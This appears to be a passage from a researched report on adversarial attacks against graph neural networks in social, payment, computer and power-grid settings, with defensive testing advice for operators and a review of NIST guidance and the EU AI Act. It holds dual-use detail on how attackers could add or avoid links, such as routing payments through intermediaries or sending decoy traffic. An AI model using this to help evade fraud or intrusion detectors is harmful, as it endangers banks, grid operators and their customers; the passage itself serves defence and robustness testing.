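| Social network | often anyone, where lists of contacts are public | any account holder, though friendships need consent | the people at either end |
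| Payment network | the bank; customers see only their own payments | any customer who can send money | nobody outside the bank, because payments stay on record |
| Computer network | the operator; an intruder sees part | anyone who controls a machine in the network | someone with access to the monitoring equipment |
| Power grid | the operator; outsiders can see major lines | the grid company, over years | the operator, or someone who damages a line |

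A public social network suits TANDIS best, especially if the target is the attacker's own account, because the attacker can then see much of the graph and both add and delete links at the target. If the target is somebody else, the attacker can only send requests, which the target may not accept. New accounts are easy to open, but the platform may notice a group of them contacting the same people. The attack only has to last until the model makes its prediction, so removing the accounts a week later may be too late.

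In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, Lan and Yuan (2026) likewise consider adding nodes more practical than editing existing records because attackers can open accounts. Their attack adds one node with one link per target, and it made models misclassify nearly 94% of targets on PubMed. However, it needs the victim model's prediction scores, and they tested it only on citation graphs.

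In a payment network, customers can add links by sending money between accounts they control, so the main cost may be fees. Each new account usually requires an identity check, and repeated circular payments may look suspicious. Past payments can't be deleted, but a fraudster who plans ahead can avoid making an incriminating payment, for example by going through an intermediary, so the missing link never appears as an edit. Few outsiders could see enough of a bank's graph to use TANDIS, but anyone can see enough of a public blockchain's graph.

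An intruder in a computer network can add links with little effort, and a few harmless connections are unlikely to raise an alarm. Changing the links of a power grid is much harder, because cutting a line is dangerous and alters the flow of power elsewhere, which the control centre would normally notice quickly. The attacker in Ren and colleagues' simulation therefore blocks measurements instead. Anyone who can falsify the records of which lines are connected could edit the graph without changing the grid itself, but that requires access to the operator's communications.

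### From citation graphs to safety-critical systems

The applied studies support the main lesson of the TANDIS experiments, that hiding the model is not enough to protect it. The decoy attack on intrusion detectors is the clearest case, because the intruder has no surrogate model and makes only feasible edits. The studies do not test whether hiding the task would help, but the operator of a fraud or intrusion detector probably could not hide it.

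The size of the accuracy drops on Cora does not carry over in the same way to these datasets, partly because their nodes have more links. An average node has about 4 links on Cora, 15 among the insurance claims, 168 among the Yelp reviews and 469 among the news articles. Five edits would change only about 1% of an average news article's links.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when the cases to be detected are rare. Only about 1% of the insurance claims are fraudulent, so a detector that missed all of them but made no other errors would still be about 99% accurate. A total failure to detect fraud could therefore lower accuracy by only about one percentage point. STACK's results on the telecom graph have a related weakness because they are averages over all users.

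The classifier is usually only one part of a deployed system. A bank may also have spending limits and staff who call customers, and a power grid has protective equipment that works without the GNN. The risk to the system depends on how many people would try an attack, what access they have, how often the attack succeeds, whether another safeguard catches it and how much harm follows if none does. The simulations measure only how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has the assumed access, so a high success rate is a reason to test a deployed system but not an estimate of its risk.

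### What an operator should check

The operator should first establish which links outsiders can edit. For each type of link, this means finding out who can create, delete or avoid it, how much money or effort that takes, and how soon anyone would notice. A fraud model might use both payments, which a customer controls, and shared identity documents, which are harder to fake. Training a second version without the easily edited links would show how much accuracy they add and whether that accuracy is worth the exposure to attack.

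Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with few links are much easier to attack, so evaluations should break down error rates by number of links. They should also report new customers and new machines separately, because an average that includes well-connected nodes can hide errors on these newer ones.

The operator should then attack the model with one to five edits per node, using only edits that a real attacker could make. The test should include random edits and simple rules, such as decoy traffic, as well as optimised attacks. The attacks should use full knowledge of the model, because an insider might have it. Five edits may be too few to be informative on a dense graph, where it would be better to base the limit on an attacker's effort, such as the number of links someone could create in a day. The operator should report the share of frauds or intrusions missed at the false-alarm rate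 that staff can handle. Certificates can supplement these tests for predictions that can be certified.

A GNN should be compared with a classifier that ignores links, because if the GNN does worse after a few edits, the links are a liability under attack. But a classifier without links can have other weaknesses. Venturi and colleagues altered features of malicious flows, such as their duration and number of bytes, and compared the two GNNs with a random forest, a standard method that judges each flow separately. On the botnet data, the forest's detection rate fell to about 10% under the largest changes, while the GNNs were barely affected. Decoy flows, however, shouldn't affect a trained random forest at all, because they leave the features of the malicious flows unchanged. Using both models would force an intruder to deceive both, but it would also raise more false alarms.

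Cases are good candidates for human review if the two models disagree or if the prediction changes when the operator leaves out the newest links. The second test takes little compute and could expose recently added links, but not deleted ones. Reviewers also need evidence from outside the graph, such as documents or a call to the customer. Otherwise, the same false links that mislead the model may mislead them too.

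When a decision must be made too quickly for a person, the operator needs an independent automatic check and a safe default if the check fails. In power grids, the check can use the known physical equations that voltages and flows must satisfy. Solving these equations would reveal the errors that Parker found, but operators would lose some of the speed that might lead them to use a GNN. Ren and colleagues also recommend checking measurements against the physics of the grid and authenticating the most influential measurements.

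### Official guidance and law

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life cycle at which they occur. These categories are useful for stating exactly what a test assumes. The guidance also covers adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences against evasion, including their limits. It doesn't specify how many edited links a GNN should withstand.

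Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical threshold. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause errors, which would include false links.

The requirement does not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the law firm Garrigues' summary, *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Annex III covers credit scoring of individuals and safety components in electricity supply, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 15 could therefore require a bank to make its credit model robust against false links but not its fraud detector, even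 if both use the same graph.
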